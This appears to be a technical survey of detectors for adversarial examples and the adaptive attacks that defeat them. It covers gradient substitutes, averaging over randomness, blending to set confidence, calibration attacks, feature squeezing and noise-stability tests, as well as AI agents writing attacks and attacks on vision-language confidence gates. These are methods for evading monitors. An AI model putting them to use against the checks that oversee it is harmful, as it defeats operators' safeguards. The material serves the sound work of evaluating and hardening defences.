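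The choice of substitute can matter greatly. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested a defence that re-encodes each brightness value as a series of 0s and 1s. The classifier's accuracy under attack was 18.5% with the simplest substitute, but fell to 3.7% with a small network trained to imitate the encoding. Tramèr and colleagues warn that the method works only if the defence is already almost differentiable, so a failed attack may just mean that the substitute was poor.

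In other cases a gradient exists but is misleading. One defence in their study keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, so even tiny changes to the picture make the loss jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random points around the picture instead of relying on the gradient at a single point. They cut the classifier's accuracy to zero, compared with 13.1% in the original evaluation. For a version of the defence that also used adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

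### Averaging over randomness

Some defences add random noise or drop random pixels each time they process a picture. A change that works for one random draw may then fail for the next, and the gradient also varies from draw to draw. The attacker's answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over n draws r₁ to rₙ:

∇ₓ E[L(f_r(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ L(f_rᵢ(x), y)

The average points towards changes that work for most draws. Carlini and Wagner used a similar idea against the detector that switches off random parts of the network. They fixed a set of these thinned networks and searched for a picture that all of them would put in the target class. The answers then varied little, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

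An attacker may need both averaging and gradient approximation to break a defence. Tramèr and colleagues studied a defence that drops random pixels and then reconstructs the picture. With gradient approximation alone, PGD left the classifier with 35% accuracy, about what the original paper reported. Adding averaging over 40 random draws at each step reduced accuracy to 15%. For a version with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, although the same network keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone. The added randomness made the adversarially trained network less robust, probably because the attack used in its training was too weak.

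Randomness can also let an attacker get a wrong answer by submitting the same unaltered picture repeatedly. One randomised classifier got some unaltered pictures wrong 5% to 10% of the time. At 5%, someone who submits the same picture 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one wrong answer.

### Adaptive in name only

Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences, nearly all of which had been tested by their own designers with an adaptive attack. Most of those attacks had seemed to fail, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 defences using well-known techniques. So they concluded that the main problem was how researchers designed their evaluations.

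One recurring fault was an inconsistent loss function, whose value can improve without bringing the attack closer to success. More steps or a better search cannot fix this, because an attack may reach the best possible loss and still fail.

One defence has a separate detector for each class and accepts a picture only if the detector for the predicted class gives a high enough score. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. Suppose the classifier now labels a picture of a truck as an airplane, the airplane detector's score is −1, the frog detector's is 0.5, and acceptance requires a score above 0. The attack will probably raise the frog score, perhaps to 3. This improves the attack's loss, but the defence still rejects the picture because the airplane score is below 0.

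Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class, made the classifier predict it, and raised only that class's detector score. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. At a false positive rate of 5%, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. The designers had not been careless, and Tramèr and colleagues had at first expected this defence to withstand attack.

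Published results can show signs of a weak attack. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious of one evaluation because attacks using two loss functions that usually perform almost equally well had succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time. The gap came from a version of PGD that left out the sign operation. It is also a warning sign if a classifier keeps some accuracy under an unreasonably large perturbation budget, since an attacker who can change a picture that much should always succeed. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defence with one detector per class, they checked that more steps and more random starts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. Such checks make a result more believable, but they cannot rule out a better attack with a different loss.

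### Can the work be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack tailored to it. They mainly compared their attacks with AutoAttack, a package of four fixed attacks that runs without tuning. AutoAttack had been tried on four of their 13 defences, and it only partly broke two that their own attacks broke completely. It also couldn't be applied directly to many of the defences, including those that detect attacks.

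A year later, Yao and colleagues automated part of the job. Their tool searches through combinations of known attacks, loss functions and changes to the network, such as removing a layer that hides the gradient. For ten of the 24 defences they tested, it found 3 to 51 percentage points more adversarial examples than AutoAttack did. The largest gain came against a defence with a detector. The tool reduced that defence's accuracy to 26.9%, compared with 77.6% under AutoAttack and 31.6% under the best attack that experts had designed by hand.

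For another detector, the search selected a fairly weak version of PGD, which worked because it didn't make the classifier overconfident. This attack reduced accuracy to 3.1%, while a hand-designed attack had reduced it to zero. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can only recombine what people put into it, and that inventing new types of attack still requires experts.

AI agents can also read a defence's code and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 51 implementations of defences from published research and 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness. The agent alters 1,000 pictures, within the usual limit on how much each can change, and breaks the defence if accuracy on them falls below half the accuracy on clean pictures. This is easier than reducing accuracy to near zero, as many hand-designed attacks do.

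The agents worked in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step, and extend that to PGD. The best model on the research code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences running, made 22 differentiable and broke 11. In one case it wrote a substitute gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels, which is useless for an attack. It never found a way round a defence's misleading gradients. Other failures had little to do with designing attacks. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, largely because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

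Results improved within months. The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the simplified ones, while a group of agents together broke 37% and 87%. These figures are from mid-2025, and newer models would probably do better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have since written attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 published methods. The agents mostly recombined parts of known methods, and the paper recommends such automated attacks as the minimum test for any defence.

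The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated was therefore too strong. Tramèr and colleagues were right that a fixed package of attacks isn't enough, but an agent that reads the code and revises its attack does the tailoring they asked for, at least for some defences. If an agent breaks a detector, the detector is weak. An agent's failure is much harder to interpret, because it may have been stopped by an old software library or by a misleading gradient that an expert would have noticed.

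## Confidence thresholds: missed attacks and false alarms

The simplest detector flags every input whose softmax confidence is below a fixed cut-off. It can be used with any classifier and needs almost no extra computation. It assumes that untampered inputs get high confidence and that attacks lower it. Both assumptions often fail, and even if they held on average, a cut-off might not separate attacks from untampered inputs.

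### The two premises

A well-calibrated classifier can give high confidence to nearly all unattacked inputs only if it is right on nearly all of them. If it is right on 80% of them, its average confidence must also be about 0.80, so a detector that flags any input with confidence below 0.85 will flag some of them. If the inputs it accepts have an average confidence of 0.95 and the ones it flags average 0.5, it flags one unattacked input in three. Noise, blur and poor light usually lower confidence further and cause more false alarms.

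Attacks that stop at the decision boundary lower the model's confidence. PGD usually raises it, so a detector that flags low-confidence images would flag clean images more often than PGD-attacked ones.

Even when a model is on average less confident on attacked inputs, its confidence scores for attacked and unattacked inputs can overlap, and the attacker can often choose where in the range an attacked input's score falls.

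### Flagging high confidence as well

If PGD leaves confidence unusually high, a detector could add an upper cut-off and accept only inputs whose confidence falls between the two cut-offs. This could catch both PGD and the attacks that stop at the decision boundary.

Adding an upper cut-off weakens the check on low confidence, because a defender who can tolerate false alarms on 5% of clean inputs has to divide that allowance between the two ends. Softmax also saturates, so many clean pictures may have a confidence very close to 1, which leaves an upper cut-off little room to separate them from attacked ones. Using the margin instead of the confidence avoids the saturation problem.

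Neither version stops an attacker who knows about it. Suppose the attacker has a picture for which the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.999, and gradually blends it with the clean original, for which that probability is close to zero. A standard network's outputs change continuously with the brightness values, so some blend gives a probability of 0.94, or any other value in between. The wrong class must rank first whenever its probability is above 0.5. The blended picture is also closer to the original than the first attack was, so it stays within the perturbation budget.

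The attacker can find the right blend by repeatedly halving the interval, and ten halvings locate it to within a thousandth of the interval's original length. Rounding the result to 256 brightness levels may shift the confidence slightly, so it makes sense to aim for the middle of the accepted range. An attacker who can produce a very confident wrong answer therefore needs little extra work to produce one with ordinary confidence.

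### Checking all the class probabilities

Two pictures can have the same confidence but divide the remaining probability differently, so a detector might learn more from the full list of class probabilities. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) proposed such a check in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* For each class, it averages the probabilities that the classifier gives to training pictures of that class. It then measures how far a new picture's probabilities are from the average for its predicted class, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

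D = Σ mᵢ ln(mᵢ / pᵢ)

Here the mᵢ are the average probabilities and the pᵢ are those of the new picture. The divergence is zero when the two lists match. This invented example has three classes, and the average probabilities for the predicted class are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03:

| New picture | Probabilities | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0 |
| Near a boundary | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.43 |
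| Extremely confident | 0.9998, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.54 |
| Usual confidence, unusual runner-up | 0.90, 0.001, 0.099 | 0.26 |

A cut-off at 0.2 would flag the last three pictures, including one with ordinary confidence. Li and colleagues set their cut-offs to flag 5% of clean training pictures.

They used the check alongside a generative classifier, which estimates how likely each class is to produce the given picture and converts these likelihoods into class probabilities using Bayes' rule. They hoped that a picture of a frog altered to pass as a truck would still have a low likelihood under the truck class. On its own, the generative classifier classified fewer than half of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so they fed it features from an ordinary network, VGG-16, which raised its accuracy to about 90%.

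The check caught more than 95% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on handwritten digits, which is consistent with this attack's tendency to produce near-ties between class scores. However, those attacks weren't designed to evade the detector. Li and colleagues also tried attacking the classifier and detectors together. This lowered the detection rate, but the classifier was right more often, which they took as a sign that the attack couldn't defeat both at once.

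Tramèr and colleagues defeated both. They first found that only one of the four terms in the classifier's score varied much between classes. They then ran PGD against that term alone, which cut accuracy below 5% on both digits and CIFAR-10. Although this attack was not designed to avoid the probability check, the check flagged only 10% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and 20% of those on digits.

They first tried to evade the check by minimising the divergence itself, but this was slow and failed. They then altered the picture so that, inside the network, it resembled a clean picture of another class. Within the usual budget of 8/255, this fooled both the classifier and the detector on 99% of CIFAR-10 pictures when they matched the classifier's decoded class scores, and on 100% when they matched the VGG-16 features. On digits, each attack worked about 90% of the time, but the classifier's internal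 randomness also made it misclassify about 10% of clean digits. With the randomness fixed, the success rate was 100%.

The failed joint attack by Li and colleagues was therefore weak evidence of security, as was Tramèr and colleagues' own failure with the divergence.

### When attacks are rare

A detector that catches most attacks can still be of little use if honest inputs vastly outnumber them. Take a service that receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks and about a tenth are honest but degraded. The figures below are illustrative, not measured, and generous to the detector in assuming that it catches 90% of attacks:

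| Input | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and clean | about 900,000 | 5% | 45,000 |
| Honest but degraded | about 100,000 | 30% | 30,000 |
| Attacked | 100 | 90% | 90 |

The detector catches 90 attacks but also flags about 75,000 legitimate inputs, so only about 0.12% of its alarms are real. Checking every alarm at 30 seconds each would take about 625 hours. Rejecting flagged inputs automatically would block 7.5% of the service's legitimate traffic. Degraded inputs make up a tenth of the traffic but cause 40% of the false alarms.

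A stricter cut-off can still leave most alarms false. With a false positive rate of 1% across all honest inputs, the detector would raise 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real even if it still caught 90 attacks. For half its alarms to be real with the same 90 attacks caught, it would have to flag only about one in 11,000 honest inputs.

If a tenth of the inputs were attacks and nothing else changed, about 57% of alarms would be real. A threshold might therefore be useful on a service under constant attack, provided the attackers haven't adapted to it. If they have, the service may still get all 75,000 false alarms but catch almost none of the attacks.

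### Attacks that leave the answer alone

An attacker may also want to change the confidence without changing the answer. For example, a lender might approve only the loans that its model most confidently predicts will be repaid. An attacker could raise the model's confidence in bad loans that it wrongly predicts will be repaid and lower its confidence in good ones, without changing the model's accuracy.

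*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced ACE, an attack that distorts a model's confidence without changing its answer. ACE computes the gradient of the model's confidence in its current answer and takes one step, as in the fast gradient sign method, to lower confidence if the answer is right or raise it if the answer is wrong. If the step changes the answer, ACE halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. The changes can be small because the image never has to cross a decision boundary.

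The measure of damage on ImageNet was the error rate among the most confident predictions, averaged over all possible confidence cut-offs. The attacker designed the changes on an ensemble of ten other ResNet-50 networks in the "indirect" attacks, and used the target's own gradients in the "direct" attacks.

| Attack | Largest change | Average error, ResNet-50 | Average error, EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
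| None | 0 | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| Indirect | 0.005 | 43.7% | 18.5% |
| Indirect | 0.05 | 45.7% | 30.1% |
| Direct | 0.0005 | 26.9% | 29.2% |
| Direct | 0.005 | 55.5% | 55.3% |

The networks' accuracy stayed at 76.0% and 77.7% throughout. Under the strongest direct attack, almost all of EfficientNet's most confident 20% of predictions were wrong. The indirect attacks probably affected ResNet-50 more because the attacker's ensemble had the same design.

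Saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase some of these changes. A change of 0.0005, for example, is only about an eighth of one brightness level. The results for a limit of 0.05 (about 13/255) do not depend on such tiny changes, but that limit is larger than the usual 8/255. An attacker using ACE must also know which of the model's answers are right, or at least have a good guess.

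Methods that usually give better confidence scores didn't prevent the damage. An indirect attack designed on other kinds of network raised the average error of an ensemble of five ResNet-50s from 6.4% to 29.1%. SelectiveNet is a network trained to decide which inputs to reject. In one version, ACE raised its error rate on the CIFAR-10 pictures it accepted from 0.67% to 8.3%.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied four variants: lowering confidence, raising it, lowering it on right answers while raising it on wrong ones, and moving it to a random value. Their main attacks need no gradients. They repeatedly query the classifier and keep a change only if it moves the confidence as intended and leaves the answer alone. These are the results for a ResNet-50 that was right on 88.1% of CIFAR-100 pictures:

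| Attack | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 |
| Lower confidence | 0.465 | 0.540 |
| Raise confidence | 0.996 | 0.124 |
| Lower on right answers, raise on wrong ones | 0.502 | 0.606 |
| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 |

Raising confidence does limited harm to an accurate classifier's calibration, because most of its answers are right. The combined attack does the most harm. In theory, it could raise the calibration error to 1 − q/K (0.991 here), where q is the accuracy and K is the number of classes. That would require the right class to tie with all 99 others. Getting it to tie with one other class is easier and leaves a confidence of up to 0.5. If all the right answers ended at 0.5 and all the wrong ones at 1, the calibration error would be about 0.56, close to the measured value.

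Detectors built for ordinary attacks were worse at catching attacks designed to lower or raise the model's confidence. One detector that looks for unusual frequency patterns had an AUROC of 1.00 against the original query-based attack on CIFAR-100, but 0.71 against the version that lowers confidence and 0.52 against the version that raises it.

Recalibration offers little protection either. Under the combined attack, a ResNet-50 with temperature scaling had a calibration error of 0.643. Obadinma and colleagues designed a method to counter these attacks by moving low scores into a higher and narrower range, which reduced the error to 0.218. This may help a threshold detector less than the lower error suggests, because if the method keeps the scores in the same order, a cut-off that flags the lowest 5% will still flag the same pictures.

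Gradient attacks can do similar damage within a small perturbation budget. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) raised the calibration error of an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 3.7% to 47.2% with a budget of 2/255, without changing its answers. Adversarial training helped considerably. The worst of four attacks raised an adversarially trained network's calibration error from 9.0% to 13.5%.

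Researchers have since extended these attacks beyond images. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) applies them to networks that classify the nodes of a graph. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests attacks that lower the confidence language models state in words. The attacks raised GPT-4's calibration error in most cases, but sometimes appeared to reduce Llama-3 70B's, probably because that model was already overconfident. A falling calibration error therefore doesn't rule out manipulation of the scores.

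### A confidence gate on a vision-language model

Vision-language models answer in free text, which is harder to keep fixed than a single class label. In August 2026, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues showed in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* that it is still possible. They altered pictures with PGD within a limit of 8/255, saved them as ordinary 8-bit images, and had the model answer again. They counted an altered picture only if the new answer matched the original character for character.

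The study tested four models on three sets of questions about pictures. Each of the twelve combinations used 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. The study measured confidence in seven ways, including the probabilities of the answer's tokens and probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict whether an answer is right from the model's internal values.

On clean pictures, the typical AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was between 0.72 and 0.83. When the attacker knew which answers were right, it fell to 0.09 or less in every combination, and 83 of the 84 individual AUROCs fell below 0.5. This is a worst case, since few attackers would know the right answers. An attacker without that knowledge can treat high original confidence as a sign that an answer is right, then lower the high scores and raise the low ones. This attack reduced the AUROC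 to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two confidence scores on which the researchers could test it fairly.

The researchers also simulated a gate that accepts an answer only if its confidence passes a cut-off. They set the cut-off to let through 10% of wrong answers on clean pictures. In the worst case, an attack designed against a different confidence score made the gate accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had rejected before.

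Using such a gate can be worse than accepting every answer. If a model is right on 70 of 100 questions, accepting all its answers gives 70% accuracy. If a gate under attack accepts 20 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones, only 44% of the accepted answers are right. After adjusting for how often each model is normally wrong, Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that the gate did worse than accepting everything in 8 of the 12 combinations, and in all 12 when the attack targeted the gate directly.

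A second model can check the answers instead, but its protection depends on the attacker not having access to it. On average, its AUROC was 0.66 on clean pictures and 0.57 under attack when the attacker had no access to it. It fell to 0.48 when the attacker could query its scores and to 0.29 when the attacker had its gradients. Training the probes against the attack made them harder to manipulate but worse at recognising right answers on clean pictures.

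The attacker needs access to the answering model's gradients and has to design each change for one picture, and the changes don't transfer well to other models. JPEG compression at quality 50 cut the range over which the attacker could move the scores by between a quarter and two-thirds. With long answers, the probes still did better than chance on two of the four models. The study didn't attack methods that compare several responses to the same question.

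### Can anyone guarantee the confidence?

A certificate is a mathematical limit on what any attack within a given distance can do. One way to get a certificate is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and combines the results. It can guarantee, with high probability, that no change within some Euclidean distance alters the answer, and can also give lower and upper limits for the confidence. If the lower limit for an unattacked picture is above the threshold, no attack within that distance can turn it into a false alarm.

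Emde and colleagues used these limits to study calibration across a collection of pictures. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Its worst case is easy to calculate because it occurs when each right answer has its lowest possible confidence and each wrong answer has its highest. If a right answer's confidence can range from 0.70 to 0.95 and a wrong answer's from 0.40 to 0.80, the worst score is the average of 0.30² and 0.80², which is 0.365.

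The expected calibration error is harder, because an attack can also move pictures from one confidence bin to another. Emde and colleagues therefore search for the worst case numerically. A search may miss it, so the result is an estimate and the true worst case could be higher. These are their results for the CIFAR-10 networks with close to the highest guaranteed accuracy:

| Euclidean distance | Guaranteed accuracy | Worst calibration error found, adversarial training | Same, with calibration attacks in training |
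|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

When perturbations are limited to the usual Euclidean norm of 0.5, even the best network could have a calibration error above 40%, which is too high for anyone to rely on its confidence scores.

In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) try to put an upper limit on the calibration error in each confidence bin, for 11 medical image tasks. The limit is the sum of the bin's error on clean images, an allowance for sampling error, and L · R, where R is the size of the attack (set to 0.1) and L is the largest gradient of the confidence among the images in the bin. For Vision Transformers tested on data like that used to set the limits, the limits held for 90% to 99% of bins under various attacks. They held less often when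 the test data differed, and for as few as 23% of bins with a ResNet-18.

This is a useful estimate but not a guarantee, because the gradient describes the confidence only near the original picture and may be much larger a short distance away. An attack could also change the bin's accuracy by flipping answers, and the allowance for sampling error doesn't limit how many it could flip. The limits are also loose. For the two smaller transformers, they differed from the measured error by about 0.3 to 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fillioux and colleagues describe the work as an exploratory first step.

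### Forced false alarms

Attackers can also trigger alarms deliberately to make people distrust the detector. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, altered texts so that a detector would report an attack while the classifier still gave the right answer. A moderator who sees many such alarms may start to ignore the detector, or the company may switch it off.

The attack inserts words into a text to trigger the detector without changing the classifier's answer. It first ranks the words in the text by how much the classifier's confidence falls when each is removed. A language model then suggests words to insert next to the highest-ranked ones. In one film review, adding "any" before "stickiness" triggered the detector and left the classifier's answer unchanged. The attacker needs to see the classifier's and detector's scores, but not their gradients.

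Rusert tested three detectors. WDR measures how the logits change when each word is removed, FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms, and UAPAD checks whether a fixed disturbance changes the answer. The table shows the share of texts they flagged when protecting ALBERT, a small language model, on news articles and film reviews. Every flagged text counts as a false alarm in the sense that no attack on the classifier had succeeded.

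| Detector | News, original | News, altered | Reviews, original | Reviews, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDR | 13.9% | 39.1% | 45.2% | 94.0% |
| FGWS | 18.1% | 68.5% | 23.6% | 93.5% |
| UAPAD | 9.6% | 57.3% | 31.3% | 82.8% |

These percentages come from the detectors' reported accuracy. The false positive rates listed in the paper are often lower (50.4% for FGWS on altered news, for example). Most of them match the drop in accuracy rather than the share of altered texts flagged.

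Three people then saw both models' outputs and judged whether texts had been altered to fool the classifier. They agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts from a real attack, and 41% of texts with forced alarms. The test used only 40 texts of each kind and didn't measure whether people lose trust in a detector over time. Forced alarms probably matter most for a detector that is otherwise precise, since moderators who already receive 75,000 false alarms have little trust in the detector anyway.

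Rusert suggests reducing false alarms by overruling an alarm when the classifier's confidence is above a cut-off, on the premise that real attacks lower confidence while text altered to force a false alarm leaves it high. With a cut-off of about 0.9, the share of altered news texts that FGWS wrongly flagged fell from 65% to 17%, but the share of real attacks it missed rose from 3% to 11%.

That trade may look better in this test than it would in practice, because the real attacks all came from a single method that swaps words for synonyms and does not try to reach high confidence. An attacker who can push the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer above 0.9 no longer has to evade the detector, because the remedy cancels the detector's alarm.

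## Detectors that test whether a prediction survives small changes

A confidence threshold relies on a single output, which an attacker can often set to an ordinary value. Other detectors classify a picture before and after a slight blur, some added noise or a similar change, and flag it if its label or confidence moves too much. Pictures that haven't been attacked usually keep their label under such changes. An attacked picture may lose its wrong label, either because the attack stopped just past the decision boundary or because the blur erases part of the attack's precisely tuned pattern.

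### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) proposed an influential detector of this kind. It squeezes a picture by removing detail that the classifier shouldn't need. Reducing the number of brightness levels rounds away small changes to many pixels. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, removes large changes to a few pixels. For photographs, the paper added a third squeezer that smooths over a wider area.

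The detector compares the class probabilities pᵢ of the original picture with the probabilities qᵢ of the squeezed one:

score = Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The score ranges from 0, when the two lists match, to 2, when the classifier is certain of a different class each time. If the probabilities change from (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) to (0.20, 0.75, 0.05), the score is 1.40. With several squeezers, the detector uses the highest score. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of a set of clean pictures exceeded it, then tested the detector on other pictures:

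| Pictures | Threshold | Successful attacks caught | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.21 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The thresholds show how much harder the task is on photographs than on digits. Images of digits are already almost black and white, so squeezing barely affects them. On CIFAR-10, about one clean picture in 20 scores above 1.14, and a score that high usually means squeezing changed the classifier's answer.

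The detector also did worst against the simplest attacks. On CIFAR-10 it caught at least 98% of Carlini-Wagner attacks, but 55% from a repeated gradient sign method much like PGD and 21% from the one-step method. Each figure comes from only about 50 pictures. Xu and colleagues suspect that the gradient sign attacks survive squeezing because they make larger changes. The repeated method also normally keeps going after the label has changed, which makes the wrong answer more stable.

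None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector, and Xu and colleagues wrote that its robustness to adaptive attackers needed more study. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) soon built an adaptive attack in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They ran two copies of the classifier, one on the picture and one on its smoothed version, and searched for a change that fooled both. Rounding brightness levels leaves no useful gradient, so they left that squeezer out of the search and checked whether each intermediate picture also evaded it. They restarted the search from random points and kept the smallest change that worked.

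The attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture tested. The attacked pictures had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals, so the detector rated them as less suspicious. The average Euclidean change rose from 0.21 without a defence to 0.60 against the detector, slightly above the usual limit of 0.5.

That increase probably overstates the protection. Beating the rounding step alone took an average change of 0.95, even though a picture that beats the whole detector nearly always beats the rounding step too. The search therefore missed smaller changes that worked.

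On digits the attack also succeeded every time, but He and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3076 from an early version of the detector. Their pictures had an average score of 0.209, far above the final threshold of 0.0029. The digit result therefore doesn't show that the final version fails, although an attacker aiming for a lower score might have reached one.

In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) got past the combined detector on both digits and CIFAR-10 by using stronger settings of existing attacks, with little visible change to the images.

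### Measuring how much of the lead noise removes

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, used random noise instead of squeezing and compared logits instead of probabilities. Their detector measures the predicted class's lead over each other class, adds noise to the picture many times, and measures the average lead again. It flags the picture if noise removes too much of the lead over any class. For predicted class a and another class j, the lost lead is

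(zₐ − zⱼ without noise) − (average of zₐ − zⱼ with noise)

These invented figures show how different attacks affect it:

| Picture | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Lost lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner, stopping at the boundary | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1.0 |
| PGD | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| PGD, averaged over noise | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Copied logits | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
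| Copied logits, averaged over noise | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

A threshold of 0.5 would flag the three standard attacks and accept the other three pictures.

Roth and colleagues tested an attack that averages PGD over the noise. This made the wrong answer more stable, but the attack was still designed to maximize the lead, so the detector caught most of the pictures. They claimed a detection rate of 71.4% for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

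Tramèr and colleagues saw that, to evade detection, an adversarial image needs a normal gap between its top logit and the others, as well as normal stability under small changes. As described earlier, copying a clean image's logits cut the detection rate to 17%.

A version of the detector that uses ten kinds of noise did worse, catching only 10% of the attacks. It also takes more computation, because it has to classify thousands of noisy copies of each picture. It flags a picture if any of the ten tests fails, so each test needs a looser threshold to keep false alarms at the same level.

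Tramèr and colleagues then adjusted the attacked picture so that its logits, averaged over noisy copies, matched those of a clean picture. The detection rate fell to 0%. Because the detector still flags some clean pictures, attacked pictures passed more reliably than clean ones. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) had independently presented a very similar attack.

The attack used the same averaging technique that had failed for Roth and colleagues, but it aimed for a normal lead instead of the largest possible one.

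### Adding a test of distance to the boundary

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019), subtitled *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, combined a noise test with a check that the picture isn't too hard to attack. An honest picture usually keeps its label under random noise, but a small aimed change can still alter it. The detector treats this vulnerability as a sign that a picture is genuine. It flags a picture if either condition holds:

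- Gaussian noise changes the class probabilities by more than a set amount.
- A gradient attack needs more than a set number of steps to change the label.

An attack that stops at the decision boundary should fail the noise test. Moving the image farther past the boundary helps it pass, but an image moved too far should fail the second test because the attack takes too many steps to reverse.

The designers tried to beat their own detector with an attack that added four objectives without tuning their weights. The adversarial input had to fool the classifier, stay stable under noise, and remain easy to attack in two different senses. Tramèr and colleagues thought one search was unlikely to satisfy all four objectives, and suspected that the first had dominated the others.

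Tramèr and colleagues also found a flaw in how the detector counted steps. Standard PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so its steps have a fixed size. The detector's version used the gradient itself, which can be 100,000 times smaller for a confident prediction than for an uncertain one. A picture close to the boundary could therefore need many steps because the classifier was confident about it. They think the detector would probably have worked better with standard steps.

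To beat both tests, they looked for a picture at the right distance from the boundary. They ran 100 steps of PGD to get a confident wrong answer, then blended the result with the original picture. At first they tried 1,000 evenly spaced blends, but this took several minutes per picture because the detector runs its own attack on every blend. The search also sometimes missed a narrow range of blends that would have worked.

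Repeated halving worked better. If a blend survived noise but was too far from the boundary, the attack moved it towards the original picture. If it was close enough but didn't survive noise, the attack moved it back towards the attacked picture. If it failed both tests, the attack started again with a new PGD picture. This reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacked pictures.

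The two tests conflict only if no distance satisfies both. Pictures that haven't been attacked must also pass both tests, so the detector has to accept some range of distances, and an attacker only needs to find a misclassified picture within that range.

### When stability adds information

A detector of this kind costs at least one extra run of the network per picture. Kalita and Singh studied whether stability reveals anything that the network's first output doesn't already contain. They used six mild changes:

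- a rotation of 2 degrees
- 10% more brightness
- 10% more contrast
- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01
- a slight blur
- JPEG compression at quality 75

Their consistency score is the average of two numbers: the share of the six changes that leave the label unchanged, and 1 minus the average change in confidence. If five of the six copies keep the label and confidence changes by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.94)/2, or about 0.89.

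Whether a change flips the label depends on the margin and on how far the logits move. Suppose the predicted class a has the logit zₐ, and a small change to the picture adds dₐ to it. Another class j overtakes it only if

zⱼ + dⱼ ≥ zₐ + dₐ

which rearranges to

dⱼ − dₐ ≥ zₐ − zⱼ

The right side is at least the margin γ, because no other class is closer to the top than the runner-up. The left side is at most |dⱼ| + |dₐ|. For any two numbers, (|dⱼ| + |dₐ|)² is at most 2(dⱼ² + dₐ²), and the sum of the squared movements of all the logits is at least dⱼ² + dₐ². Together these give

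γ ≤ √2 · ‖d‖

where ‖d‖ is the Euclidean length of the whole movement. For the logits (4, 1, 0), the margin is 3, so no movement shorter than 3/√2, or 2.12, can flip the label. Lowering the first logit by 1.5 and raising the second by 1.5 has exactly this length and produces a tie.

The network's first output already contains the margin, so stability can add information only if the size or direction of the output's movement provides more. By Kalita and Singh's redundancy condition, if right and wrong predictions with the same original logits move in the same way, no score that uses both the logits and the stability measurements can rank them better than the best score based on the logits alone.

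That best score need not be softmax confidence, so experiments still have to show how the two compare. On clean pictures, the consistency score was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in every group of networks:

| Networks | Softmax confidence, AUROC | Consistency score, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks with only the last layer retrained | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Vision transformers with only the last layer retrained | 0.891 | 0.855 |
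| Networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 |

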